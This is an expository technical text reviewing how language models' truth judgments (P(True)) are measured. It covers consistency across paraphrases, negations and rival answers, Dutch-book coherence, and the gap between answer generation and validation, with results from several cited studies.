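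The absolute values of stability deserve little weight, because a second way of estimating the conditional probabilities pushed the scores toward 1. Part of the link between probability and stability comes from the definition. In the paper's three-valued logic, "Given *x*, *P*" can never be more probable than *P*, so a perfectly coherent model's weakest belief would have a stability of 0. The real probabilities almost never satisfied that logic exactly, though correcting them usually meant changing them by only a few percentage points. A mistaken belief can also have a high stability score if it survives all counterevidence.

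### Averaging over wordings

New context can justify a new credence, but rewording a claim shouldn't change the credence, so differences between wordings can be treated as measurement error. The simplest estimate of the credence is then the mean of P(True) over several wordings, reported with the spread of the values. Here are five wordings with invented values of P(True).

| Statement | P(True) |
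|---|---|
| Nicaragua borders Honduras. | 0.55 |
| Honduras borders Nicaragua. | 0.70 |
| Nicaragua and Honduras share a border. | 0.80 |
| Honduras is one of Nicaragua's neighbors. | 0.62 |
| Nicaragua and Honduras are neighboring countries. | 0.88 |

The mean is 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.13. Dividing 0.13 by √5 gives a standard error of 0.06, which estimates how much the mean would typically vary across sets of five similar wordings.

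Averaging the values from different wordings never gives a worse Brier score than the expected score from picking one wording at random. The claim is true, so the squared errors of the five values average 0.098, while the squared error of their mean is 0.084. The difference, 0.014, is the variance of the five values. The best single wording has a squared error of only 0.014, but nobody knows beforehand which wording that is.

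An error that all the wordings share survives the averaging. Suppose the log-odds from wording *j* are

$$\ell_j = e + b + \varepsilon_j$$

where *e* is the value the claim deserves, *b* is a bias common to every wording, and $\varepsilon_j$ is an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. With *k* wordings, the expected squared error of the average is $b^2 + \sigma^2/k$. In the example, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.51. If the model also leans toward "False" with *b* = −1, the expected error is 1.51 with one wording and 1.10 with five, and no number of wordings can bring it below 1. The spread gives no warning, because the bias moves all five log-odds by the same amount.

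Five paraphrases put to the same "True or False?" question are likely to share any bias toward one answer. Averaging questions whose expected answers differ, as Huang, Lu and Cai did with "wrong" and "right", can cancel a bias toward "no". Checks that use only paraphrases can also miss larger errors. For every model in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), judgments of a claim and its complement disagreed more than judgments of paraphrases did.

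When *Truth in Contrast* averaged its evidence score over five pairs of headings instead of using one, the AUROC rose only modestly, from 0.673 to 0.689, and the ECE worsened slightly, from 0.137 to 0.145. This suggests that most of the remaining error was common to all five pairs. *AfriSyCo* warns that a result can hold across several planned wordings and fail sharply under a similar one, and recommends reporting the spread of results across several wordings.

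### One credence or several

Mahaut and colleagues suggest that a model may not have a single credence in a claim, in which case the spread across wordings is not simply measurement error. They argue that a model that has stored a fact independently of its wording should be equally confident in every equivalent formulation, and that large differences show that it relies too much on surface features.

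Under the betting interpretation of credence, a model that acted on its judgments in the table would pay up to $88 for a ticket worth $100 if Nicaragua and Honduras are neighboring countries. It would sell a ticket on "Nicaragua borders Honduras" for $55. The two tickets always pay the same, so no single credence matches both prices, and a model that made both trades at those prices would lose $33 whether or not the countries share a border.

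The other reading is that the model has a settled view and the truth query measures it badly. The replies to negative questions support this reading, because the meaning of the models' "yes" changed while the judgments in their sentences stayed nearly the same. A researcher who scored only the first word would have mistaken the change in meaning for a change in judgment.

That explanation works less well for paraphrased statements. The probe used by Mahaut and colleagues reads no verdict word, yet its scores still varied widely for some facts. The same prompt gives essentially the same token probabilities every time, so the variation is not random noise. The Hindi results also suggest a difference inside the model, because training it on its own English scores improved its judgments.

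Whether one credence can summarize a model's scores across wordings probably depends on the claim. When all the wordings give similar values, one credence is a good summary and the remaining spread is minor noise. But if five wordings score 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95, it would be wrong to report their mean as a credence of 0.50, because the model accepts or rejects the claim depending on how someone phrases it. A consistently undecided model would have the same mean but score 0.50 on every wording.

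## Are judgments of a claim, its negation and its rivals consistent?

A model's credences in "Nicaragua borders Honduras" and "Nicaragua does not border Honduras" should add up to 1, because exactly one of the two statements is true. The same holds for any claim and its negation, and for any list of rival answers of which exactly one is right.

Consistency checks need no answer key, and they can reveal a bias toward answering "True". Paraphrases still agree under such a bias, but the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to more than 1.

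### Two sums and their repair

Suppose a model gives a P(True) of 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation. These sum to 1.2 instead of 1. The 0.5 for the negation implies 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the claim, so the two queries give two estimates of the model's credence in the claim, 0.7 and 0.5. Averaging the estimates gives 0.6 for the claim and 0.4 for the negation. Normalizing, which divides each P(True) by their sum, gives 0.58 and 0.42.

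If a question has exactly three possible answers and separate truth queries give them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the sum is 2.0, so normalizing halves each number. Averaging the judgments of a claim and its negation subtracts half of the excess over 1 from each number, and the equivalent for three rivals is to subtract a third of the excess from each.

| Statement | P(True) | Normalized | Equal shares of the excess removed |
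|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Negation | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Rival A | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Rival B | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Rival C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Normalizing the credences and subtracting an equal amount from each give nearly the same results for a claim and its negation, but not for a claim and its rivals. Normalizing suits a model that inflates every credence by the same factor, and subtraction suits one that adds the same amount to each. Subtraction can push a small credence below 0. Both methods assume that the list of answers is complete. If an answer is missing, the others get too much credence.

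### A claim and its negation

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B as participants in a simulated discussion. The prompt contained a claim, the participant's current probability for it, other participants' reported probabilities and, in some conditions, evidence. The model then stated a new probability, so these results concern stated credences, not P(True). The researchers also made a twin of each prompt, replacing the claim with its opposite and every probability *p* with 1 − *p*. The two replies should add up to 1.

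Across 2,304 situations from a running simulation, Qwen's paired replies added up to 1.18 on average. The average fell to 0.89 when the prompt also showed the official source for the claim. On 48 real claims from fact-checking organizations, the average was 1.19, but individual errors were larger than this suggests because sums above and below 1 cancel. For the claims that fact-checkers had refuted, the sums averaged 1.02 but typically differed from 1 by 0.29.

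Some of the opposites for the real claims differed from them in tense or modality, so the researchers built 24 artificial situations with exactly two outcomes, such as a sealed box that holds either a red or a blue token. All three models were inconsistent here too, and the inconsistency was two to ten times as large as the change in their answers under a paraphrase. The word "not" can't fully explain this, because "the token is blue" contains no negation. Replacing it with "the token is not red" made Qwen and Llama less consistent and Gemma more consistent.

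With evidence in the prompt, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs of complementary probabilities summed to exactly 1. The average discrepancy over all 288 was 0.17, so the other 73 must have been off by about 0.67 on average. Sampling 80 replies per prompt didn't remove the inconsistency. A reminder that complementary probabilities sum to 1 helped Gemma, but it increased Qwen's discrepancy by about 0.1 when the prompt contained no evidence.

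The researchers also tried the averaging repair. If the sum differs from 1 by δ, the repaired credence has a Brier score δ²/4 lower than the mean score of the two replies, whichever statement is true. If the claim is true in the example of 0.7 and 0.5, the replies have squared errors of 0.09 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.17. The repaired credence of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16, which is better than that mean but worse than the 0.09 from the original wording.

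In the simulation, repaired numbers go back into later prompts, so the guarantee no longer applies. Brier scores were measured after five rounds with evidence visible.

| Model | Original claim | Opposite claim | Averaging repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.116 |

The repair beat the mean of the two wordings for every model, but beat the better wording only for Gemma.

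*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) measured something closer to P(True), the normalized probability of an affirmative first token. It tested four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements such as one mountain being higher than another. The table gives the median distance between 1 and the sum of the probabilities for a claim and its negation.

| Model | Russian yes/no prompt | English true/false prompt |
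|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.35 | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.10 | 0.23 |

A distance of 0.94 means the model gave nearly the same extreme verdict to a claim and its negation. These figures come from a breakdown that Dragonevskiy made after his planned analysis, in a single-author preprint. The planned analysis pooled negation with easier checks and found median inconsistencies below the threshold he had set for abandoning the project. He also discarded a first run because one answer letter matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted some answers.

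The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities. On the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, its median inconsistency over negations and paraphrases was 0.43 to 0.48, out of a maximum of 0.5. Its judgments were least consistent on facts where its confidence was low.

### Rival answers and suggestibility

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) proposes *suggestibility* as an explanation for such failures. A model that knows little about a topic tends to rely on the prompt, so it gives a claim more credence simply because the claim appears there. For example, a model that knows nothing about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to each of "Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980" and "Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1990".

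They treat the effect as a multiplier. Let $f(c)$ be the confidence that the model reports in claim *c*, $f^{*}(c)$ the credence it would have without the suggestion, and β the inflation, assumed to be about equal for all rival answers to one question. If the underlying credences of a complete set of rivals *C* add up to 1, then

$$1 = \sum_{c \in C} f^{*}(c) \approx \sum_{c \in C} \frac{f(c)}{\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta \approx \sum_{c \in C} f(c)$$

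Dividing each reported confidence by the total therefore recovers the underlying credence.

To test the hypothesis, Wang and Stengel-Eskin gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 trivia questions, took ten candidate answers per question from the model itself, and added up the candidates' renormalized P(True). If suggestibility is the cause, totals should be higher on questions the model gets wrong, whereas a model that recognized its ignorance would reject every candidate and have lower totals on those questions. Some totals for wrongly answered questions were near 0, but the mean and median for these questions were both higher than for correctly answered ones. The same pattern appeared with GPT-4.1 on harder questions and with claims from generated biographies. Many totals for correctly answered questions were also above 1, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute to the model guessing some answers correctly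 without knowing them.

One question asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. The correct answer is 3, but GPT-4.1 answered "2" and stated 100% confidence. Asked separately about other numbers, it also stated 100% for 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and 80% for 5 and 10. The total was 9.56 after a small correction, so the normalized confidence in "2" was 0.10.

Their method is called distractor-normalized coherence, or DINCO, where a distractor is an alternative answer. It collects distractors with beam search, a procedure that keeps several highly probable continuations at each step and so produces distinct answers. But these answers may be paraphrases of one another, or of the main answer, and counting them all would inflate the total. A small separate model therefore estimates whether one statement entails or contradicts another, and these estimates become two weights:

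$$w_{\text{unique}}(c) = \frac{1}{\sum_{c' \in C} P(c' \text{ entails } c)}, \qquad w_{\text{contra}}(c) = \frac{P(c_0 \text{ contradicts } c) + P(c \text{ contradicts } c_0)}{2}$$

Here $c_0$ is the main answer and *C* the set of distractors. Two equivalent distractors each get a uniqueness weight of ½, and a distractor that merely rewords the main answer gets a contradiction weight of 0. The normalized confidence is

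$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c \in C} f(c)\, w_{\text{unique}}(c)\, w_{\text{contra}}(c)\right)}$$

If three distinct answers receive judgments of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the first one's normalized confidence is 0.9/2.0 = 0.45. If the second and third are paraphrases of each other, each counts half, so the total is 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 1.45 and the first answer's confidence is 0.62. Without the floor of 1 on the total, low judgments such as 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 would normalize to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, although the low total may only mean that the right answer is missing from the list.

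DINCO then averages this number with the share of sampled answers that match the main one, because the answer a model is most likely to generate is often not the one it rates highest (the two matched on 592 of 1,000 questions). The next table shows the effect of normalizing alone and of the full method, which used five distractors and five samples.

| Model and task | ECE, P(True) | ECE, normalized | ECE, DINCO | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, normalized | AUROC, DINCO |
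|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-32B, trivia | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.863 |
| GPT-4.1, hard factual questions | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.729 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-8B, claims in biographies | 0.433 | 0.191 | 0.076 | 0.625 | 0.681 | 0.767 |

Normalizing improved the ranking in all four rows. It improved calibration most where P(True) was worst, but it raised the ECE for the larger Qwen model. Much of the full method's gain in calibration came from sampling. The weights are essential, because normalizing Qwen3-8B's trivia judgments without them gave an ECE of 0.358 and an AUROC of 0.778, both worse than for unnormalized P(True).

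Part of the improvement in ranking comes from reducing saturation. On the trivia questions, about a third of pairs of answers had the same P(True) from Qwen3-8B, mostly because so many scores were at the top. Any threshold that accepted a useful share of the right answers also accepted at least 24% of the wrong ones. After DINCO, 99.8% of pairs had different scores. Normalizing can separate two answers that both score 1.00, because the model may also accept rivals to one but not to the other.

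It can also give a defensible answer a low score. A trivia question asks what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*, and the answer key gives "a machine gun". Qwen3-8B answered "a gun" with a P(True) of 1.00. It also gave 1.00 to "a bomb" and "a stash of drugs", and 0.99 to "a jar of pickles". The scores of all the candidate answers summed to 5.91, so the normalized confidence in "a gun" was 0.17. That fairly reflects how little the model knew, but the original score would have been more useful to someone checking only this answer.

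Besides suggestibility, a shared prior could push totals above 1. Zhu and Griffiths found incoherent probability judgments in language models in 2024 and, according to Wang and Stengel-Eskin, explained them with a theory of human judgment in which the same prior affects every estimate. If the prior pulls each estimate a fifth of the way toward 0.5, a coherent set of credences in *n* rivals adds up to 0.8 + 0.1*n*. That is 1.3 for five rivals but exactly 1 for a claim and its negation, so a model can pass the negation test and still fail on longer lists.

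### Betting against the model

Both sums are special cases of a general requirement that philosophers and statisticians usually state in terms of bets. If the model's credences violate it, a bettor who trades at those credences can be sure of a profit, as with the two wordings of the Nicaragua claim. For example, a bettor who sells the model a $100 ticket on the claim for $70 and another on its negation for $50 earns $20 whatever happens, because exactly one ticket pays. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a finite set of credences allows a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution matches those credences.

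The proof is short. List the possible outcomes, of which exactly one will happen, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if claim *i* is true in outcome *j* and 0 if it is false. A bettor buys $b_i$ tickets on claim *i*, each of which costs the model's credence $p_i$ and pays 1 if the claim is true. A negative $b_i$ means selling. The profit in outcome *j* is

$$G_j = \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Suppose the credences are coherent, meaning that some outcome probabilities $\pi_j$ satisfy $p_i = \sum_j \pi_j M_{ij}$ for every claim. Then the average profit under those probabilities is

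$$\sum_j \pi_j G_j = \sum_i b_i \Bigl( \sum_j \pi_j M_{ij} - p_i \Bigr) = 0$$

An average can't be 0 if every term is positive, so no Dutch book exists. The converse holds because the coherent lists of credences, which are the weighted averages of the columns of *M*, form a convex shape. An incoherent list lies outside this shape, so a flat surface separates the two. If the stakes $b_i$ are the components of a vector perpendicular to that surface and pointing toward the shape, then $\sum_i b_i M_{ij}$ is larger than $\sum_i b_i p_i$ for every outcome $j$, so the profit is always positive.

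Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned this into a measure of incoherence. They computed the largest profit that a bettor staking 1 unit in total can guarantee. The credences can be made coherent by changing each by at most this amount, and no smaller limit is enough. For 0.7 and 0.5 the profit is 0.1, the same as the change made by the averaging repair. For 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 it is one third.

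Fifteen models received the last 60 daily returns of a stock and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. Fourteen such questions, each asked in a separate session, covered four ranges and all their combinations. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0 (in standard deviations), 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334, so a bettor could place three bets at these probabilities and make a guaranteed profit of 0.0111 per unit staked.

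The average guaranteed profit over 100 such cases ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For a claim and its negation, a profit of 0.199 would correspond to probabilities whose sum is about 0.4 away from 1. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Some of the newer models may have seen the actual returns in training, which makes their accuracy scores harder to interpret but doesn't affect the coherence measure.

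Betz and Richardson had already measured the probabilistic consistency of language models in 2023 and explored ways to improve it. Andrews and Sarkar's method adds a simultaneous test of all the constraints that a set of questions implies. Their main model did worse when the questions had more logical links. They compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how tightly the questions constrained one another. The guaranteed profit was 0.001 higher for the more tightly linked sets about two stocks and 0.002 higher for those about two days. Those increases are large relative to the model's baseline of 0.002.

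Irrelevant notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," also made the forecasts less coherent. The effect was significant for most of the seven notes tested, and some increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The most harmful were a layperson's gut estimate of 70% and a remark expressing optimism. These experiments used stated probabilities for future events, so the effects may not be the same size for P(True) on settled facts.

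### Is a shown claim evidence for itself?

Wang and Stengel-Eskin concede that suggestible judgments may not be strictly irrational. Each truth query shows a different claim, so each contains different information. People usually have some reason for the claims they put forward, so the appearance of a claim can be evidence that it is true. The judgments then answer different questions and need not add up to 1.

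Bayes' rule shows how far this can go. Suppose a model knows nothing about an actor's birth year and considers 50 years equally likely. Suppose also that a share *t* of the claims that people submit are true, and that the false ones are spread evenly over the wrong years. After a prompt names 1980, the probability of 1980 should be

$$\frac{\frac{1}{50}\,t}{\frac{1}{50}\,t + \frac{49}{50}\cdot\frac{1-t}{49}} = t$$

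If 60% of submitted claims are true, a model that doesn't know which year is correct should give a credence of 0.6 to whichever year the prompt names. Its credences for fifty rival years would add up to 30, yet they would be perfectly calibrated on the claims people actually submit. For the same reason, a model that knows nothing should give every statement a credence of 0.5 in a test where half the statements are true.

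This defense works only if claims reach the model in the assumed way. When a program lists ten rival answers and asks the model about each, at most one is true, and being on the list is no evidence that an answer is true. A score of 0.6 for each is badly miscalibrated, and normalizing the scores corrects this. The raw score is best understood as a credence in the claim *given that someone proposed it*, which depends on a guess about who is asking.

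Dragonevskiy argues that a model's credence can also depend on whether the question is formal or informal. If the training text has two authors, one who asserts a claim and wrote 80% of the formal passages, and one who denies it and wrote 80% of the informal ones, a perfect predictor gives the claim 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. These are correct predictions of who is writing, but a user's choice to ask formally is no evidence about the claim, and the difference between the two credences allows a Dutch book. He thinks next-token training rewards this behavior and a larger model would not lose it.

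The defense does not explain all the observed failures. If people's claims tend to be true, showing a model a claim should raise its credence in that claim, so its credences in a claim and its negation should sum to more than 1. But Qwen's sum is 0.89 when the source is visible. The defense also doesn't justify letting a phone's battery level affect credence about a stock, since the battery level is no evidence about the stock.

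Models are far more consistent when they get all the questions in one conversation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built 30 sets of related questions about future events and tested for three errors: giving different probabilities for equivalent descriptions, giving probabilities that should sum to 1 but don't, and giving an event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and error type had violations in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B made one error in 30. Andrews and Sarkar also found almost no incoherence when their main model answered all 14 questions in one prompt.

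Filbry and colleagues infer that models can apply the rules of probability but have no common set of beliefs that persists across conversations. The results could also come from simple subtraction, since a model that has just written 0.7 for a claim can subtract to get 0.3 for its negation. Wang and Stengel-Eskin avoid joint prompts because this arithmetic hides the inconsistency they want to measure. In their trivia test, asking Qwen3-8B for ten guesses with probabilities in a single reply gave an ECE of 0.341, worse than the 0.240 of plain P(True).

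### Consistent and wrong

Consistent credences can be entirely wrong. A model that gives 0.95 to "Spiders have six legs" and 0.05 to its negation passes the negation test, and so does one that gives 0.5 to everything. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody can construct a Dutch book against this forecaster.

Training for consistency alone can produce models whose credences are consistent but inaccurate. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on factual questions, with an added penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's credences. On new negation pairs, the median inconsistency fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, accuracy on simple chains of reasoning dropped to chance. Either every credence moved to 0.5, or the credences became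 extreme and agreed with one another but not with the facts. Adding a squared-error penalty on statements known to be true or false largely prevented these failures. Accuracy on new facts was then 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained without the consistency penalty.

Low inconsistency can be equally uninformative in a model without this training. Dragonevskiy's 7-billion-parameter model scored near zero on his pooled measure of inconsistency, but it was also close to maximally confident about almost everything, including statements about fictional entities.

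Inconsistent credences always contain some error. If the sum of the credences in a claim and its negation differs from 1 by δ, their mean squared error is at least δ²/4, whether or not the claim is true. This minimum is only 0.01 for credences of 0.7 and 0.5. For a pair whose sum is off by 0.94, it is 0.22, nearly as high as the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Moving an inconsistent pair to the nearest consistent values always lowers its total squared error, but it doesn't necessarily make more verdicts correct. When Dragonevskiy made this correction to an untrained model's answers, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on negation pairs and fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of equivalent questions.

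## Do truth judgments agree with answer-generation probabilities?

A model can answer a question or judge a proposed answer. Researchers call it a generator in the first task and a validator in the second, and they call a mismatch between the two the generator-validator gap. Each task yields a number that could be read as the model's credence in an answer. The first gives the probability of generating the answer, and the second gives P(True).

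### What agreement could mean

Suppose two models generate the same answers with the same probabilities when asked for the capital of Australia, but judge the truth of those answers differently (the numbers are invented).

| Answer | Generation probability | P(True), model A | P(True), model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

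Model A's truth judgments rank all three answers in the same order as its generation probabilities, but the numbers differ. Model B's judgments and generation probabilities agree only on the top answer. Matching top answers are enough for a program that just answers questions, but using one number to estimate the other requires the numbers to match.

A model's truth judgments and generation probabilities can differ even if the model is coherent. Suppose it has a credence of 0.6 that Australia's capital is Canberra and 0.4 that it is Sydney, and a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Always answering "Canberra" earns 0.6 points on average, while sampling answers in proportion to its credences earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The model therefore does better by generating "Canberra" with probability 1, though its credence is still 0.6. *Why Language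 Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most popular benchmarks score answers this way, so training a model to do well on them could widen the difference.

When a question has several correct answers, each answer's generation probability tends to fall below its P(True), because the answers split the generation probability but can each have a high P(True).

### How the two numbers relate in a coherent model

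Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, worked out the relationship for an idealized agent. The agent considers many possible answer keys. Each key *v* marks every possible reply as right or wrong, and the agent has a credence *p*(*v*) in each. Its judgment of a reply *y* is its total credence in the keys that mark *y* as right. To answer a question, it draws a key according to these credences and then picks one of the replies that the key marks as right, choosing *y* with probability π(*y* | *v*):

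$$p_V(y) = \sum_{v:\,v_y=1} p(v), \qquad p_G(y) = \sum_{v:\,v_y=1} p(v)\,\pi(y \mid v)$$

Since π is at most 1, this agent never generates a reply with a probability higher than its credence in it. The model that always says "Canberra" does, but it isn't incoherent, because it answers from the most likely key instead of sampling one. So the result below holds for agents that sample from their beliefs, but it may fail for a model that post-training has pushed toward its best guess.

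The agent can also respond to a request for a *wrong* answer, and $p_{G'}(y)$ is the probability that it then produces *y*. Let *a* be the average chance of saying *y* under the keys that mark it right, when the request is for a right answer. Let *b* be the average chance of saying *y* under the keys that mark it wrong, when the request is for a wrong one. Then $p_G = p_V\,a$ and $p_{G'} = (1-p_V)\,b$, and dividing one by the other gives

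$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1-p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \cdot r(y), \qquad r(y) = \frac{b}{a}$$

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 that radon is a noble gas. Suppose also that, whether asked for a noble gas or for something that isn't one, it would answer "radon" 2% of the time if it were sure that radon was a correct answer. It then answers "radon" with probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 when asked for a noble gas, and 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 when asked for something that isn't one. The ratio of these probabilities is 9, which is the odds for a credence of 0.9. Neither probability alone determines the credence, because both also depend on how often the agent mentions radon.

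Nobody can observe *r* in a real model, so Rodriguez and colleagues assume that it is about 1. That seems doubtful for many questions. Most things are not noble gases, so an agent asked for a wrong answer has more to choose from and would probably name radon less often. If it did so 0.5% of the time, the ratio would be 36, which corresponds to a credence of 0.97. The error matters less for ranking answers to a single question. If *r* is the same for every answer, it shifts all the log-odds by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking.

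The corrected score is therefore $\log p_G(y) - \log p_{G'}(y)$. The paper also tests a version that takes less compute, which subtracts the log-probability of *y* without any prompt, similar to the correction for rare wordings that Holtzman and colleagues proposed in 2021. The tests used fixed sets of right and wrong responses to each prompt. The tasks were following instructions with checkable requirements (such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders), writing Python programs, and naming members of a category. The table shows how well each generation score separated right responses from wrong ones, and how strongly it correlated with the model's truth judgments. The programming results are for Gemma 4 31B and the others for Gemma 2 9B, both instruction-tuned.

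| Task and measure | Raw log-probability | Minus log-probability without a prompt | Minus log-probability as a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, AUROC | 0.575 | 0.810 | 0.645 |
| Instructions, correlation | 0.163 | 0.440 | 0.253 |
| Programs, AUROC | 0.657 | 0.729 | 0.711 |
| Programs, correlation | 0.341 | 0.224 | 0.385 |
| Category members, AUROC | 0.669 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Category members, correlation | 0.315 | 0.500 | 0.480 |

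Part of the apparent gap therefore comes from how common a response is, and subtraction removes that part without any training. On the programming task, however, the simpler correction improved the ranking but weakened the correlation. Rodriguez and colleagues also capitalized the variable names in all the correct programs to make correct responses unlikely, so frequency probably matters less for programs people normally write.

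### Early tests of whether models accept their own answers

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) begins with an example from September 2023, in which ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15 but replied "False" to "7+8=15, True or False".

Counting how often a model accepts its own answers would give a perfect result to a model that accepts everything. Li and colleagues therefore asked for deliberate mistakes as well. In arithmetic, the model wrote one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, and then judged an answer in a fresh prompt. It counted as consistent if it accepted the answer it had offered as correct or rejected the one it had offered as incorrect. In trivia, it saw both of its answers and had to pick the correct one. Guessing gives 50% in either design. These are the percentages of consistent pairs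 in June 2023:

| Model | Arithmetic | Trivia | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.6 | 95.3 | 75.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.7 | 89.6 | 79.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 84.4 | 86.9 | 77.0 |
| Alpaca-30B | 53.9 | 79.9 | 59.9 |

The other tasks included changing one number in an equation to reach a given total, on which no model exceeded 66%. All four models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The method also counts some correct judgments as inconsistent. If a model tries to write a wrong answer but writes the right one, later judging it "True" lowers the model's score.

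### Ranking many candidate answers

This kind of consistency concerns one or two answers per question and uses only the verdict. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the 2026 one, compared the two scores over a range of candidate answers. For each question-answer pair, it took the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" in a truth query and the log-odds of the answer's first token in response to the open question, then correlated the two across all pairs.

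For Gemma 2 2B, a small base model, the correlation between truth judgments and answer-generation probabilities was 0.76 on categories ("A poodle is a kind of...") and 0.58 on finding synonyms in context. Much of this correlation arises because both scores are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Among the right answers alone, the correlations fell to 0.55 and 0.33. On two other sets that contained only right answers, they were 0.19 for trivia and 0.06 for predicting the last word of a passage.

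The two measures disagreed in both directions. "Fruit" was the model's most probable continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet it replied "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It accepted that a poodle is a mammal, but "mammal" as a continuation ranked only 554th among all the examples in the test. The poodle case need not be a fault, since people would usually say that a poodle is a kind of dog. The 2025 paper held that a consistent model's two scores should correlate across all answers. The 2026 paper argues that we should not expect this, even of a rational agent, without first correcting for frequency and competition between answers. A coherent model would therefore also show some of the gap measured in 2025.

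A low correlation also doesn't show which of the two scores is better. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* on about 1,700 single-answer questions about who wrote a book, made a product, released a record or married a given person. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from a model and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. A second model labeled the answers as right or wrong. For each score, they computed the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer ranked higher. This is like AUROC but compares only answers to the same question.

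P(True) ranked answers better than generation probability did for all three models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and all four kinds of question. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length did not eliminate the difference. In one example, Gemma 2 9B had trouble with the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" because B58 is the name of both a Volvo bus and a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Generation probability | P(True) | Trained probe |
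|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The six answers form eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer ranks higher in three of the pairs by generation probability, in five by P(True), and in all eight by the probe, which reads the model's internal activations. The model generates "BMW" about 63 times as often as "Volvo" but judges the two answers almost equally likely to be true. P(True) is better evidence than generation probability, but it is still poor evidence because it is above 0.9 for four of the six answers.

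Part of P(True)'s advantage is that it doesn't divide probability among paraphrases such as "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo". Gekhman and colleagues scored individual strings, so their experiment doesn't show how P(True) would compare with the total probability of all wordings of an answer.

The probe ranked answers better than P(True) in every setting. Averaged over the models, its score was 40% higher than that of the best method based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as factual knowledge that the model's outputs fail to express. The probe had an advantage, since they trained it on labeled answers, though the questions were about other facts.

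A model can contain information that favors an answer it almost never generates. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not generated it once. These results are for the probe, so they do not show that P(True) would recognize the same answers.

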